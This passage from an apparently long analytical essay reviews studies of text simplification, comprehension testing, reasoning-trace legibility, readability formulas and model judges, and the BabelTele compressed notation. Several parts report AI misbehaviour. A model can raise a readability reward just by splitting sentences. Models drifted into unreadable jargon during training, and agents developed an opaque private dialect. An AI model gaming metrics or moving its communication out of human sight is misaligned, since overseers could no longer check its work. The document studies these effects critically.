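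Their questions also make errors more informative. One wrong option attracts readers who found the right information but misunderstood it, another attracts those who took in a different part of the passage, and a third has no support in the text. If a rewrite moves readers from the unsupported option to the first one, it has helped them somewhat, even though their scores stay the same.

The Google trial had no group that answered the questions without reading a text, so we don't know how much people already knew or could guess. Random assignment made prior knowledge similar across groups, so the lack of a no-text group doesn't bias the 3.9-point gain, but it makes the gain harder to interpret. If people could answer 35 percent of the questions without the text, the original added 9.3 points and the simplified version 13.2, about 40 percent more. If they could answer only 20 percent, the original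 added 24.3 points and the simplified version 28.2, about 16 percent more.

Asking people what they know is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested 150 people on summaries of biomedical research, and those who called themselves experts on a topic had the lowest accuracy. The Google trial relied on self-reports to exclude people with a background in the subject.

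Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) also used self-reports in *ReLay*, which compared expert-written health summaries with summaries that a model personalized after a conversation with the reader. They chose topics so that average familiarity was nearly the same for both kinds of summary. Comprehension was higher with the personalized summaries, but all 50 participants read the expert-written ones first, so practice may explain some of the increase. In the Google trial, separate groups read the original and simplified versions, so order couldn't affect the comparison.

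### Answer leakage in the rewrites

Questions written from the original can still favor the rewrite. The three largest gains in the trial, of 38, 28 and 28 points, were all on PubMed questions. In each case, the correct option uses plain wording that appears in the rewrite but not in the original. For example, the original passage on lung disease mentions "diffuse interstitial fibrosis". The simplifier changed this to "widespread scarring", and the correct option also mentions scarring.

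A reader may have chosen that option because the rewrite taught them what fibrosis is, as simplification should, or because they matched the word "scarring" without understanding the sentence. The question writers used plain language so that participants could understand the options, but this gave an advantage to whichever text was also in plain language. Agrawal and Carpuat used questions that readers can't answer by simple word matching, and the correct option usually doesn't appear word for word in the passage.

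In other cases, the simplifier added the answer to the text. One original passage uses the word "heliopause" without defining it, and one of the questions asks what the heliopause is. The rewrite defines it as a boundary with interstellar space, so its readers only have to find the answer, which a careful reader of the original could work out.

In a finance passage, the simplifier added patents and buildings as examples of two kinds of assets. Neither was in the original, but both appear in the correct answer to a question. The overlap may be a coincidence, since these are common examples, or it could have come from Gemini, which the researchers used for ideas on a small portion of the questions. Hiding the rewrites from the question writers doesn't prevent such overlap if models from the same family contribute to both the rewrites and the questions.

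The researchers report no check for leakage. They could compare the wording of each correct option with both versions of the passage and calculate the gain separately for questions where only the rewrite matches. They could also add a group that reads the original with a short glossary of the definitions used in the rewrite. If that group did as well as the readers of the rewrites, the definitions would explain the gain, and rewording the rest would have added little. Ardila and Kakarmath distinguish simplification from explanation, which often adds information, but many of the rewrites do both.

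A delayed test would show whether the benefit lasts. People who answered without the text in view did so right after reading it, so their results reflect only short-term memory. Someone reading about a relative's diagnosis or a new lease needs to remember the content for longer. Researchers can invite the same people back after a week, but they have to recruit more people at the start because some won't return.

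### How many people and how many texts

A gain of about 4 points is small enough that a test needs a large sample to detect it. Suppose 50 percent of answers are correct with the original and 54 percent with the simplified text. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, called 80 percent power, and accept a 5 percent risk of finding one where none exists. These choices give the multipliers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the number of independent answers per group:

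n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.04² ≈ 2,440

Answers from the same person are correlated, because someone who reads carefully tends to get several questions right. If each person answers five questions and the correlation between their answers is 0.2, the test needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8, times as many answers as it would if they were independent. That comes to about 4,400 answers, or 880 people, per group. The table shows how this changes with the number of questions.

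| Questions per person | Answers per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,440 | 2,440 |
| 5 | 4,400 | 880 |
| 10 | 6,800 | 680 |
| 20 | 11,700 | 590 |

Asking each person more questions greatly reduces the number of people needed at first, but makes little difference after about ten questions. The trial would still need nearly 490 people per group no matter how many questions each person answered. Detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many people.

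The Google trial had about 800 people per group, each answering about 10 questions, which was enough to detect a 4-point gain overall. The confidence interval for the overall gain is about 1.5 times as wide as it would be if all the answers were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.15 between answers from the same person. Each subject area had only about 130 people per group. If the correlation is 0.2, a comparison of that size has 80 percent power to detect only gains of about 9 points or more, and PubMed is the only subject area with a reported gain that large.

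Answers about the same text are also correlated. Guidroz and colleagues calculated a score for each person and compared the group averages, which treats the people as a sample but the 31 texts as fixed. Their interval therefore shows how much the gain might change if other people read the same passages. Someone deciding whether to use the simplifier on new passages needs a wider interval, because simplification helps readers more with some texts than with others.

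Suppose the true gain varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 31 texts, this adds a standard error of 10 / √31, or 1.8 points, to the 1.2 points from differences between people. The combined standard error is √(1.8² + 1.2²), or about 2.2, and the interval for the overall gain becomes roughly −0.3 to 8.1. For the five PubMed texts, the interval becomes about 4 to 25. The PubMed result would still be convincing, but the overall result would not, because its interval includes zero.

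Recruiting more people can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of texts. The researchers added people because selecting passages and writing questions takes a lot of manual work. A team with a fixed budget could instead use a hundred passages and have each person read a random few. Its analysis should allow the comprehension gain to differ between texts. Guo and colleagues allowed some abstracts to be harder than others, but they did not allow the relation between a metric and comprehension to differ between abstracts.

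### Whether the model-run scores predicted the human gain

The trial shows that the final system helped people with some texts. It does not show that the 824 rounds of refinement contributed to this, because no group read text produced with the researchers' original prompt. An unrefined request for plainer English might have produced the same 3.9-point gain.

Guidroz and colleagues also don't report whether the rewrites with the best readability and fidelity scores helped people most. They could check this with their existing data by scoring all 31 originals and their rewrites, then comparing each text's change in score with how much the rewrite helped readers. The result would be rough, because with 31 texts a correlation has to be about 0.5 to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

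The researchers report that gains tended to be larger on questions that people often got wrong with the original text, especially when fewer than 40 percent of answers were correct. Some of this pattern would appear even if simplification had no effect. If the people who read the original did badly on a question by chance, another group would probably do better on it with any version. The researchers could remove this bias by using half of the people who read the original to identify the hard questions and the other half to calculate the gain.

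Guo and colleagues did test whether automated scores predict comprehension, but they used different scores from Google's. They took 50 biomedical abstracts and compared a human-written plain-language summary of each with six versions by GPT-4. Readers answered more questions correctly with the human-written summaries, although the GPT-4 versions scored as more readable on standard formulas. This is a more demanding test than Google's, which compared simplified text with the original.

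Only one of the ten automated scores they examined, QAEval, significantly predicted how well people answered. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can find the answers in the summary, so it resembles the quiz in the study-notes example. Two measures of coherence fell just short of significance. The others, including one trained on human preferences between simplified texts, showed no clear relation. None of the ten was a language model instructed to rate readability, so we can't infer how well Google's readability score would have predicted people's answers.

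A score may also be useful for comparing systems but not individual texts. Agrawal and Carpuat found that SARI, which compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with those in human rewrites, reliably ranked simplification systems. In Guo and colleagues' data, SARI did not predict how well people understood particular summaries. Google's loop used average scores to choose between prompts, which is closer to ranking systems. A developer who used the same scores to choose the best of thirty rewrites of one passage would need separate evidence that the scores work for individual texts.

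## Reasoning traces and summaries rated by people

Researchers often ask people to rate a text instead of testing what they understood. Ratings are easier to collect because they don't require questions with known answers. But two studies that compared people's ratings with model results seem to contradict each other.

Both studies examined reasoning traces, the text that some language models write before they give an answer. For example, a model asked to estimate a patient's kidney function may copy figures from the medical notes, try a formula and correct a mistake before stating a result. Users can often read this text, so it matters whether a trace that works well for models also suits people.

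### Traces that lead models to the same answer

Pal and colleagues tested whether one model's reasoning trace leads other models to the same answer. They used five models, ranging in size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. They removed sentences that stated the answer from each trace, then put the trace where the receiving model's own reasoning would normally go. They also built combined traces by repeatedly having two models each generate a short continuation and a third select the one it rated most predictable.

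The main measure is consistency, the share of model pairs that give the same answer. Consistency rose from a baseline of 25 percent to 66 percent. On a second set of tasks, where a model has to infer an instruction from five examples, it rose from 54 to 62 percent.

Models that agree may all be wrong, so accuracy must be measured separately. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models on the medical problems.

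| Trace given to the models | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Each model's own | 32 |
| From Nemotron (1.5 billion parameters) | 23 |
| From OpenThinker (7 billion) | 24 |
| From GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 39 |
| From QwQ (32 billion) | 37 |
| From DAPO-Qwen (32 billion) | 38 |
| Best combined trace | 40 |

Agreement rose by 41 points, but accuracy rose by at most 11. Two models can't agree on the right answer more often than either model gives it, so with accuracy at about 40 percent, at least 26 of the 66 points of agreement must be on wrong answers. A weak model's trace also made stronger models less accurate. GPT-OSS answered 45 percent of the problems correctly with no trace, but only 24 percent with Nemotron's.

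Training can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning on the medical problems and passed their traces to the other five. With traces from a DeepSeek model, consistency rose from 11 to 39 percent while accuracy went from 30 to 29 percent. With traces from a Llama model, both rose by about 20 points. A developer who rewarded agreement alone couldn't tell these two outcomes apart.

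For the human part of the study, 15 computer science and healthcare researchers rated traces from four configurations: GPT-OSS alone, DAPO-Qwen alone and two combinations. Each person saw five examples and rated, from 1 to 5, how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed from them, and how confident they were that they had understood. They also ranked the traces from most to least understandable. Configurations that produced more agreement between models tended to get higher ratings.

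Pal and colleagues advise caution because they compared only four configurations. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and recruiting more raters wouldn't change that. The comparisons between individual configurations also look more certain than they are. Fifteen people rating five examples each can give at most 75 ratings per configuration, but the significance table in the appendix lists 375 pairs for every comparison, so the same ratings must have been used in several pairs.

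The preferences may also reflect a dislike of how GPT-OSS writes. GPT-OSS wrote all of the text in one of the two less popular configurations and some of it in the other. It wrote none of the text in the two popular ones, although it picked the continuations in one of them. Other models answered 39 percent of the problems correctly with GPT-OSS's traces and 38 percent with DAPO-Qwen's, but people rated the clarity of GPT-OSS's traces 1.16 points lower. A re-styling control could put all four traces into the same format and length before people rate them.

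Pal and colleagues also point out that people only judged the traces and didn't use them for a task. The medical calculations require expertise many participants lacked. Someone who can't do a calculation can say whether the steps look clear, but may not notice a wrong formula. Since many of the answers the models agreed on were wrong, a useful human test would check whether people also adopt those answers after reading the trace.

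### Traces used as training data

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) found that people gave their lowest ratings to the traces that were most useful for training models. The questions require matching dates. For example, one lists a man's past employers and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. The list shows that he was there from 1965 to 1966 and worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum.

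The researchers trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on such questions and their correct answers. They placed one of four kinds of reasoning trace between each question and its answer. The first kind was the long, unedited traces that DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, produced for questions it answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, turned these into the second and third kinds, which were summaries of under 100 words and explanations of the answer. A simple program generated the fourth kind, which stated the relation between the dates and quoted the relevant facts.

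For the ratings, 100 people recruited online read the same five questions with the model's answers and traces. Each person saw only one kind of trace, so 25 people rated each kind. After each question they rated six statements, such as "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion". At the end they answered three workload questions from the NASA Task Load Index. The interpretability column below averages the ratings of the six statements. Higher scores are better for interpretability, but lower scores are better for workload.

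| Trace | Interpretability | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Model accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited R1 | 3.40 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.58 | Highest for three of four models |
| Summary | 4.48 | 2.87 | 2.39 | 2.04 | Usually in between |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 2.42 | Usually in between |
| Program-written | 4.77 | 2.31 | 2.86 | 2.42 | Lowest |

The unedited R1 traces were best for training and worst for people, and the program-written traces were the reverse. The workload ratings were more mixed, as people found the summaries least frustrating but said the explanations took the least effort. Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings can't be 4.65, so they are probably averages. They also report that R1 traces were not significantly more mentally demanding than summaries or explanations, which is hard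 to reconcile with gaps of more than 1.7 points. The interpretability ratings are therefore more reliable evidence.

Much of the difference in ratings may come from length. Summarizing the R1 traces raised their interpretability score by 1.08 points, more than three quarters of the gap between them and the program-written traces. The summaries are a rough re-styling control, although GPT-4o-mini may have changed more than the length.

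Bhambri and colleagues plot the accuracies for the four kinds of trace but don't print the figures. Their companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), gives exact figures for the program-written traces and compares them with two alternatives. In one, the models trained on questions and answers with no trace. In the other, the program wrote traces that named the wrong relation and quoted the wrong facts, but the final answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of new questions answered correctly.

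| Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |

All three models were less accurate when trained on the traces that people rated highest than when trained on the answers alone. For the two smaller models, incorrect traces worked better than correct ones. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that the models learn the form of the trace but not its meaning. The results differed on questions that people had typed into a search engine, where correct traces gave both smaller models their best results. For Qwen3, accuracy was 26.3 percent with correct traces and 3.4 percent with answers alone.

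### How both results can be true

The two studies measure different uses of a trace. In the medical experiment, a model reads the trace for the problem it is about to answer, so the trace helps if it contains useful information about that patient. In the dates experiment, a model trains on thousands of traces and then writes its own for new questions. A long R1 trace may be good training material because it shows many intermediate steps, even though a person checking one answer doesn't need most of them.

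A program-written trace can work well for one of these uses and badly for another. For the question about Haigazian University, the trace quotes the line that names the museum. A model given this trace with the question would almost certainly answer correctly, because the trace contains the answer. But models trained on these program-written traces were the least accurate, so neither result could be used to predict the other.

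The studies also compared different kinds of text. Pal and colleagues compared unedited reasoning traces with each other, while Bhambri and colleagues compared unedited traces with summaries, explanations and fixed templates. Suppose two unedited traces have model scores of 50 and 60 and human ratings of 3.0 and 3.6, while two summaries have model scores of 40 and 45 and ratings of 4.3 and 4.6. Within each pair, the text with the higher model score also has the higher rating. But both summaries have lower model scores and higher ratings than either trace, so someone who compared a trace with a summary would conclude that higher model scores go with lower ratings, even though the reverse is true among the traces alone.

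The studies also differed in their tasks and raters. In one, researchers rated traces for medical calculations, which need several steps. In the other, members of the public rated traces for questions about dates, which usually need one or two facts. A single experiment could connect the studies by using all four kinds of trace for the same problems, both as prompts and as training data, and having the same people read them. It should also measure whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones with each kind of trace, since neither study tested that.

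### Similar ratings, different comprehension

People can give two texts the same rating but understand one better, so it is worth testing comprehension as well as collecting ratings. Guo and colleagues did both when they compared human-written biomedical summaries with GPT-4 versions. Readers answered three multiple-choice questions with the summary in view and rated its simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. They then wrote down what they remembered with the summary hidden. Finally, they compared the summary with the original abstract and rated how much of the content it captured, how accurate it was, and whether it added helpful background.

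| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratings for simplicity, coherence, content and accuracy | No significant difference |
| Rating for background | One GPT-4 version lower, the others similar to the human-written summaries |
| Multiple-choice questions | More correct answers with the human-written summaries |
| Recall | No significant difference |
| Readability formulas | All GPT-4 versions easier than the human-written summaries |

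Someone looking only at the ratings would have concluded that GPT-4 could replace the human writers. The ratings also didn't show whether the model had followed its instructions. Of the six GPT-4 versions, the one whose prompt stressed simplicity was rated lowest for simplicity.

The human-written summaries were also the shortest. Readers could look back at the text while answering the questions, so some of these summaries' advantage may come from having less text to search. That would fit the recall result, although the recall measure is crude. It counts the words a reader's notes share with the summary, so a reader who explained the findings in their own words would score poorly.

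When a reader rated a summary one standard deviation higher, their comprehension score was about 4 to 5 percentage points higher. This is consistent with the main result because the rating and the answers come from the same person reading the same text. Someone who can follow a summary, whichever version it is, will tend to rate it higher and answer more questions correctly.

An invented example shows how this can happen while average ratings barely differ. Suppose 70 percent of readers can follow the human-written summary and 60 percent can follow the GPT-4 version. Those who can follow the summary they read answer 90 percent of the questions correctly and rate it 4.2 on average. The others answer 50 percent correctly and rate it 3.8 on average.

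| | Human-written | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 78% | 74% |
| Average rating | 4.08 | 4.04 |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a difference of 0.04 points with 80 percent power takes about 9,800 readers per group. If comprehension scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting the 4-point difference with the same power takes about 880 readers per group. A rating costs less to collect than a test score, but a study using ratings would need about eleven times as many readers here to reach the same conclusion.

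Readers can also think they understood a text when they did not. In *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, 514 people read simplified ChatGPT answers about nine clinical situations. At least 89.5 percent called each answer clear. But while 87.4 percent correctly understood the answer about one situation, only 63.0 percent understood the answer about another, so more than a quarter of the readers must have called that answer clear and misunderstood it. For a patient choosing a treatment, such an answer is worse than an obviously confusing one, because a patient who thinks they understood it has no reason to ask a doctor what it means.

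Ratings and test scores sometimes agree. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, the personalized summaries that people understood better also got higher ratings. But a researcher who has only ratings can't tell whether test scores would agree with them. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* describes a blinded trial in which 13 assessors, 11 of them laypeople, found the model's summaries more readable than those by human researchers. People may also understand the model's summaries better, or ratings and comprehension may differ, as Guo and colleagues found.

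### Readability formulas and model judges

Many researchers do not ask people at all and use a readability formula instead. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* reviews 31 studies of language models that simplify text for patients, and its main finding is that the models improve readability scores. The most popular of these formulas in research on plain-language summaries is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

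grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade level of 9.9. Splitting every sentence in half lowers the grade level to 6.0, even if the text still doesn't explain any of its terms. A model rewarded for a low grade level can therefore increase its reward just by splitting sentences.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* compares formulas and language models using people's ratings of reading ease for 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relation.

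| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall, the best formula | 0.37 |
| Language models | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Flesch-Kincaid wrongly places a medical abstract about "glycochenodeoxycholic acid" at grade 10, partly because the abstract shortens the term to "GCDC", which the formula treats as a short word. It also overestimates the difficulty of a children's text about making electricity from artificial leaves, giving it a graduate-level score because the text contains long but familiar words such as "electricity". The best language model rated the abstract 1 out of 5 for readability and the children's text 4.

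The advantage of language models over the best formulas is less certain than it appears in the table. With 60 summaries, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.36 to 0.71 for a correlation of 0.56, and about 0.13 to 0.57 for a correlation of 0.37. The researchers also tried three prompts for the language models and reported the best one's scores in their main results, which favors the models slightly.

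The human ratings came from *Know Your Audience* (2024), which found that they depend heavily on how well the reader knows the topic. People new to a topic rated simpler summaries much easier to read than complex ones, while people who already knew the topic rated both kinds about the same. A model that matches the average rating may therefore predict poorly what a beginner finds readable.

Guo and colleagues found that readers rated human-written and GPT-4 summaries alike but understood the GPT-4 summaries less well, so even a perfect prediction of the ratings would have missed the difference in understanding. Choosing by Flesch-Kincaid score would have favored the GPT-4 summaries. A language model might also have chosen them, because the human-written summaries came from a collection called CELLS, which the best model judge in *Evaluating the Evaluators* gave an average of only 2.2 out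 of 5, close to the 2.0 it gave ordinary medical abstracts.

The judge has not scored the GPT-4 versions, so we don't know whether it would have preferred them. Guo and colleagues already have comprehension scores for all seven versions of each of the 50 summaries, so a researcher would only need to run the judge on those 350 texts and check whether it gives higher scores to the versions that people understood better.

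## Compressed text that models read well and people read poorly

Developers often pay for each token (a short piece of text) that a model reads, so they have a reason to shorten the documents and messages they give to models. They have little reason to keep them readable if no person will see them. Zhu and colleagues had language models rewrite documents in a dense notation, then tested how well people and other models could answer questions about the rewritten documents.

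### A notation written for models

Zhu and colleagues use only a prompt to produce a compressed notation they call BabelTele. They ask a model to reduce a text to as few tokens as possible and tell it that the reader will be another language model. The model may ignore grammar, take the most compact word from any human language, and replace conjunctions or whole sentences with emoji, punctuation and mathematical symbols. It must keep all the information, and other models must be able to understand the result without a key.

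In one of their examples, a short explanation of photosynthesis became:

`光合: CO2+H2O::(ox/red)<>O2!+Glucose.💧-e-,CO2+e-`

The Chinese characters stand for photosynthesis. The rest means that carbon dioxide and water become oxygen and glucose, with water losing electrons and carbon dioxide gaining them.

A longer example condenses a Chinese court judgment about an apartment sale. One line contains `Δ1 lend qual=>Joint liab`, which means a property developer lent its license to others and is therefore jointly liable with them. A reader has to know that Δ1 is the developer, which only the top of the document explains.

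### What the models could recover

The abstract's main claim is that BabelTele keeps 99.5 percent "semantic fidelity" at 27.9 percent of the original length. Fidelity is a reader model's accuracy at answering questions with the compressed text, divided by its accuracy with the original. If no question covers a detail, the compressed text can omit it without lowering the score. The compressing model never saw the questions, so it couldn't just write down the answers.

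A private code would work only for the model that wrote it. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues had six models compress long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The same six models then answered 214 multiple-choice questions about the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reader | Original | DeepSeek's version | Gemini's | GPT's | Claude's | Qwen's | Kimi's |
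|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT | 94.4 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Claude | 94.9 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen | 94.4 | 77.6 | 83.6 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| Kimi | 93.0 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 72.0 | 68.7 |

DeepSeek answered 202 questions correctly (94.39 percent) with the original passages, 193 (90.19 percent) with GPT's compressed versions, and 149 (69.63 percent) with Kimi's. Its fidelity was 95.5 percent with GPT's versions and 73.8 percent with Kimi's.

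Those percentages are probably too high, because the researchers didn't test how well a model could answer without any text. Suppose DeepSeek could get 40 percent right by guessing or from prior knowledge of the stories. The original would then add 54.39 points to its score, and Kimi's version would add 29.63. Kimi's version would therefore preserve 54 percent of the model's gain, and GPT's version would preserve 92 percent.

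Accuracy depended more on which model compressed the text than on which model read it. Averaged over all six readers, accuracy ranged from 72 percent with Kimi's versions to 92 percent with GPT's. Averaged over all six compressors, it ranged from 80 percent with Kimi as the reader to 88 percent with Gemini. Kimi understood its own versions less well than every other model did, so they were probably not written in a code that only Kimi could read.

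Part of GPT's advantage may come from compressing less. According to a newsletter summary of Zhu and colleagues' paper, GPT kept roughly 75 percent of the original length in the cross-model tests, while Gemini kept less than 5 percent. The best results in the table therefore don't show that every model can read text cut to a quarter of its length.

Accuracy scores also don't show how much extra reasoning the compressed text requires. DeepSeek generated an average of 473 reasoning tokens per answer with the original, 773 with GPT's version and 2,493 with Kimi's. The cost of those extra tokens can cancel the savings from compressing a short document. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which tested prompts with the grammar stripped out, found that compressing a model's input raised costs and lowered accuracy across models and datasets.

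For some uses, a plain summary works nearly as well as BabelTele. In a test of memory for long conversations, Gemini answered 64.8 percent of questions correctly with the original text, 62.5 percent with BabelTele and 61.1 percent with ordinary summaries. The summaries and the BabelTele versions each used about half as many tokens as the original. A developer who expects people to inspect the stored notes could keep them in plain English and lose about 1.4 points of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that BabelTele's advantage is larger under stronger compression.

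### The test with students

For the human comparison, Zhu and colleagues used 10 QuALITY passages with three questions each. They paid university students to read either the original passages or BabelTele versions written by Gemini, and recorded how many questions the students answered correctly and how difficult they found the task.

The students did worse with BabelTele and rated it more difficult. Their accuracy was 56.1 percent with the original and 35.8 percent with BabelTele, according to the newsletter summary, which puts the paper's chart into numbers. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. Their margin over guessing was about two thirds smaller with BabelTele, at 11 points instead of 31.

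Zhu and colleagues don't state how many students took part, so we can't calculate a confidence interval for the 20-point loss. If each version received 90 independent answers, the interval would run from about 6 to 35 points. Correlation between answers from the same student would widen it. A real loss is still very likely, given how strange the text looks, but its size is uncertain.

Accuracy with the original text was also low, at 56 percent. The passages are long, and some students may have skimmed them. A student who skims the original would lose little accuracy when the text becomes unreadable, so more careful readers might have shown a larger drop.

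In the same summary, Gemini scores 90.0 percent with the original and 98.7 percent with BabelTele, which would mean compression helped the model. The second figure can't be exact, because Gemini answered the 30 questions in three runs, and out of 90 answers, one error gives 98.9 percent and two give 97.8 percent. In the larger test, Gemini's accuracy fell from 97.2 to 88.3 percent with its own compressed versions.

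That larger test is better for comparing models with people, because it includes five models that played no part in writing Gemini's versions. Those five lost 11 to 14 points, or 15 to 20 percent of their margin over guessing, while the students lost about 65 percent of theirs. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of questions, but the gap is wide enough to matter.

### Shortening or notation

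In the small test, the researchers gave models three versions of each passage: the original, a plain-language summary and BabelTele. The summary was a control because it was also rewritten and shortened but remained readable. The researchers compared students only on the original and BabelTele, so the students' loss could come from the missing text, the notation or both.

The published results don't show how much of the students' 20-point loss came from shortening the text and how much came from BabelTele's notation. If students had scored 54 percent with a plain summary of the same length as the BabelTele version, shortening would account for 2 points of the loss and the notation for 18. If they had scored 40 percent, shortening would account for 16 points and the notation for 4.

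Automated measures can't settle the question because their results conflict. Zhu and colleagues calculated the Dale-Chall readability score, which rises with sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. They also calculated perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The perplexity figures below are for Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Dale-Chall score | Unfamiliar words | Perplexity |
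|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3 | 36% | 9.6 |
| Plain summary | 13.5 | 56% | 11.3 |
| BabelTele | 16.7 | 80% | 176.6 |

The plain summary's Dale-Chall score differs from the original's by half as much as BabelTele's does. The summary's perplexity is close to the original's, so by that measure almost all of BabelTele's difference comes from its notation. Neither measure was designed for this purpose. The Dale-Chall formula is meant for English prose, and perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. Other models could still use BabelTele text even though it was hard to predict.

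Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by having a third group of students read plain summaries of matching length. A fourth group could read BabelTele that a model had translated back into ordinary English without seeing the original. If the fourth group did as well as the third, the compressed text had kept the necessary content and the notation was the obstacle. The researchers would need to check that the model hadn't filled gaps from its own knowledge of the story.

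The students also had no training in the notation. People can learn shorthand, chemical formulas and chess notation, which all look meaningless at first. The compressed judgment uses π for the plaintiff and Δ for the defendant, as American law students already do. A student who reads both Chinese and English would recover more of the judgment than one who reads only English. The models had no special training in the notation either, but their training data included most of its languages and symbols.

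The experiment therefore measures how well people read BabelTele the first time they see it. An hour's practice and a key to the common symbols might recover part of the loss, but probably not all of it, because the model chooses abbreviations separately for each document and readers can't learn those in advance.

### From several models to people

Despite these weaknesses, the study shows that a text isn't necessarily clear to people just because models from several families can use it, even if the developer chose those models carefully. BabelTele passes a test on models from six companies, at least when a strong model writes it, but people read it poorly.

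*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* also supports the conclusion that models can read such text well, though it uses different material. It finds that strings that look incomprehensible to people carry information that different models can use on different tasks. Models trained on instructions rewritten in this form performed about as well as models trained on the ordinary versions.

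One counterexample shows that text can be easy for models to read and hard for people, but not how often this happens. BabelTele is an extreme case because the prompt explicitly gives up human readability. Anyone who opened the compressed judgment would see the problem immediately and wouldn't give it to a client. Zhu and colleagues also didn't train a model to maximize another model's score, so their results don't show that such training would produce unreadable text on its own.

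Some signs suggest that models can start writing unreadable text without being asked to. In *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, Belshaw quotes a developer's account of reinforcement learning in which a model's reasoning drifted into invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emoji. This happened in only a few training environments. The model typically changed its style shortly before it answered a person, so the text meant for people may have stayed readable.

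The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing *The Guardian*, reports that AI agents studied by the company Emergence developed their own dialect of English while interacting, and that other agents adopted it. One phrase described a paper that had eaten three cold hands and was becoming more honest each time. The words are familiar and the grammar is normal, but an outsider can't tell what the phrase means. Kommersant mentions no comprehension test, so the only evidence that people find the dialect hard to follow is the observers' impression.

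Conversely, text that looks ordinary can be easier for people but harder for models. In *(Dis)improved?!*, Anschütz, Damaratskaya and colleagues ran models on text from nine automatic simplification systems in three languages. The English models, including GPT-4o-mini, did significantly worse on the simplified text, while simplification helped people in the Google trial. But the two studies used different texts and tasks, so they don't show opposite effects for the same text.

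To show that ordinary-looking text can help models without helping people, researchers would need to give the same texts and questions to people and to held-out models. They could compare a plain summary with an optimized one of equal length, after checking that people can't tell which is which. If the optimized summary helped the held-out models but not the people, neither strange symbols nor length could explain the difference.

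They could also rewrite each passage in several steps between plain English and BabelTele. The first step might remove only repetition, the next might remove connecting words, and later ones could add abbreviations and symbols. Testing people and models at each step would show whether human accuracy starts to fall while the text still looks normal. Zhu and colleagues already have 13 prompts that compress text to different degrees, but they used them to test models.

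The analysis has to compare the human gain with the model gain directly. Suppose models gain 8 points from an optimized summary, with an interval of 6 to 10, and people gain 3, with an interval of −3 to 9. The first gain is statistically significant and the second isn't, but people might still have gained as much as the models did. If the human interval ran from 1 to 5 instead, the researchers could conclude that people gained something, but less than the models.

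## Reasoning traces scored by panels of weaker models

Most people who read a model's explanation know less about the subject than the model does. A developer who can't test explanations on such people might test them on weaker models instead, hoping that text that helps a weak model also helps a person who couldn't solve the problem alone. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) offer a way to score reasoning traces using weaker models. They designed the score to find traces that small models can check or learn from, not to predict what people understand.

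### Transfer utility

The score, called transfer utility, measures how soon a trace becomes useful. The researchers take a trace that reached the right answer and cut it off after every third sentence, which gives a series of longer and longer openings. They give a weak model the problem and one opening, as if the weak model had written it, and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. A program then marks the answer right or wrong. Plotting accuracy against the share of the trace shown gives a curve, and transfer utility is the curve's average height:

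transfer utility = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₅₀) / 50

Here a₁ is the weak models' accuracy when they see at most the first 2 percent of a trace, a₂ is their accuracy when they see the first 2 to 4 percent, and a₅₀ is their accuracy when they see the first 98 to 100 percent. Each value is an average over all of a writer's eligible traces, with each weak model weighted equally.

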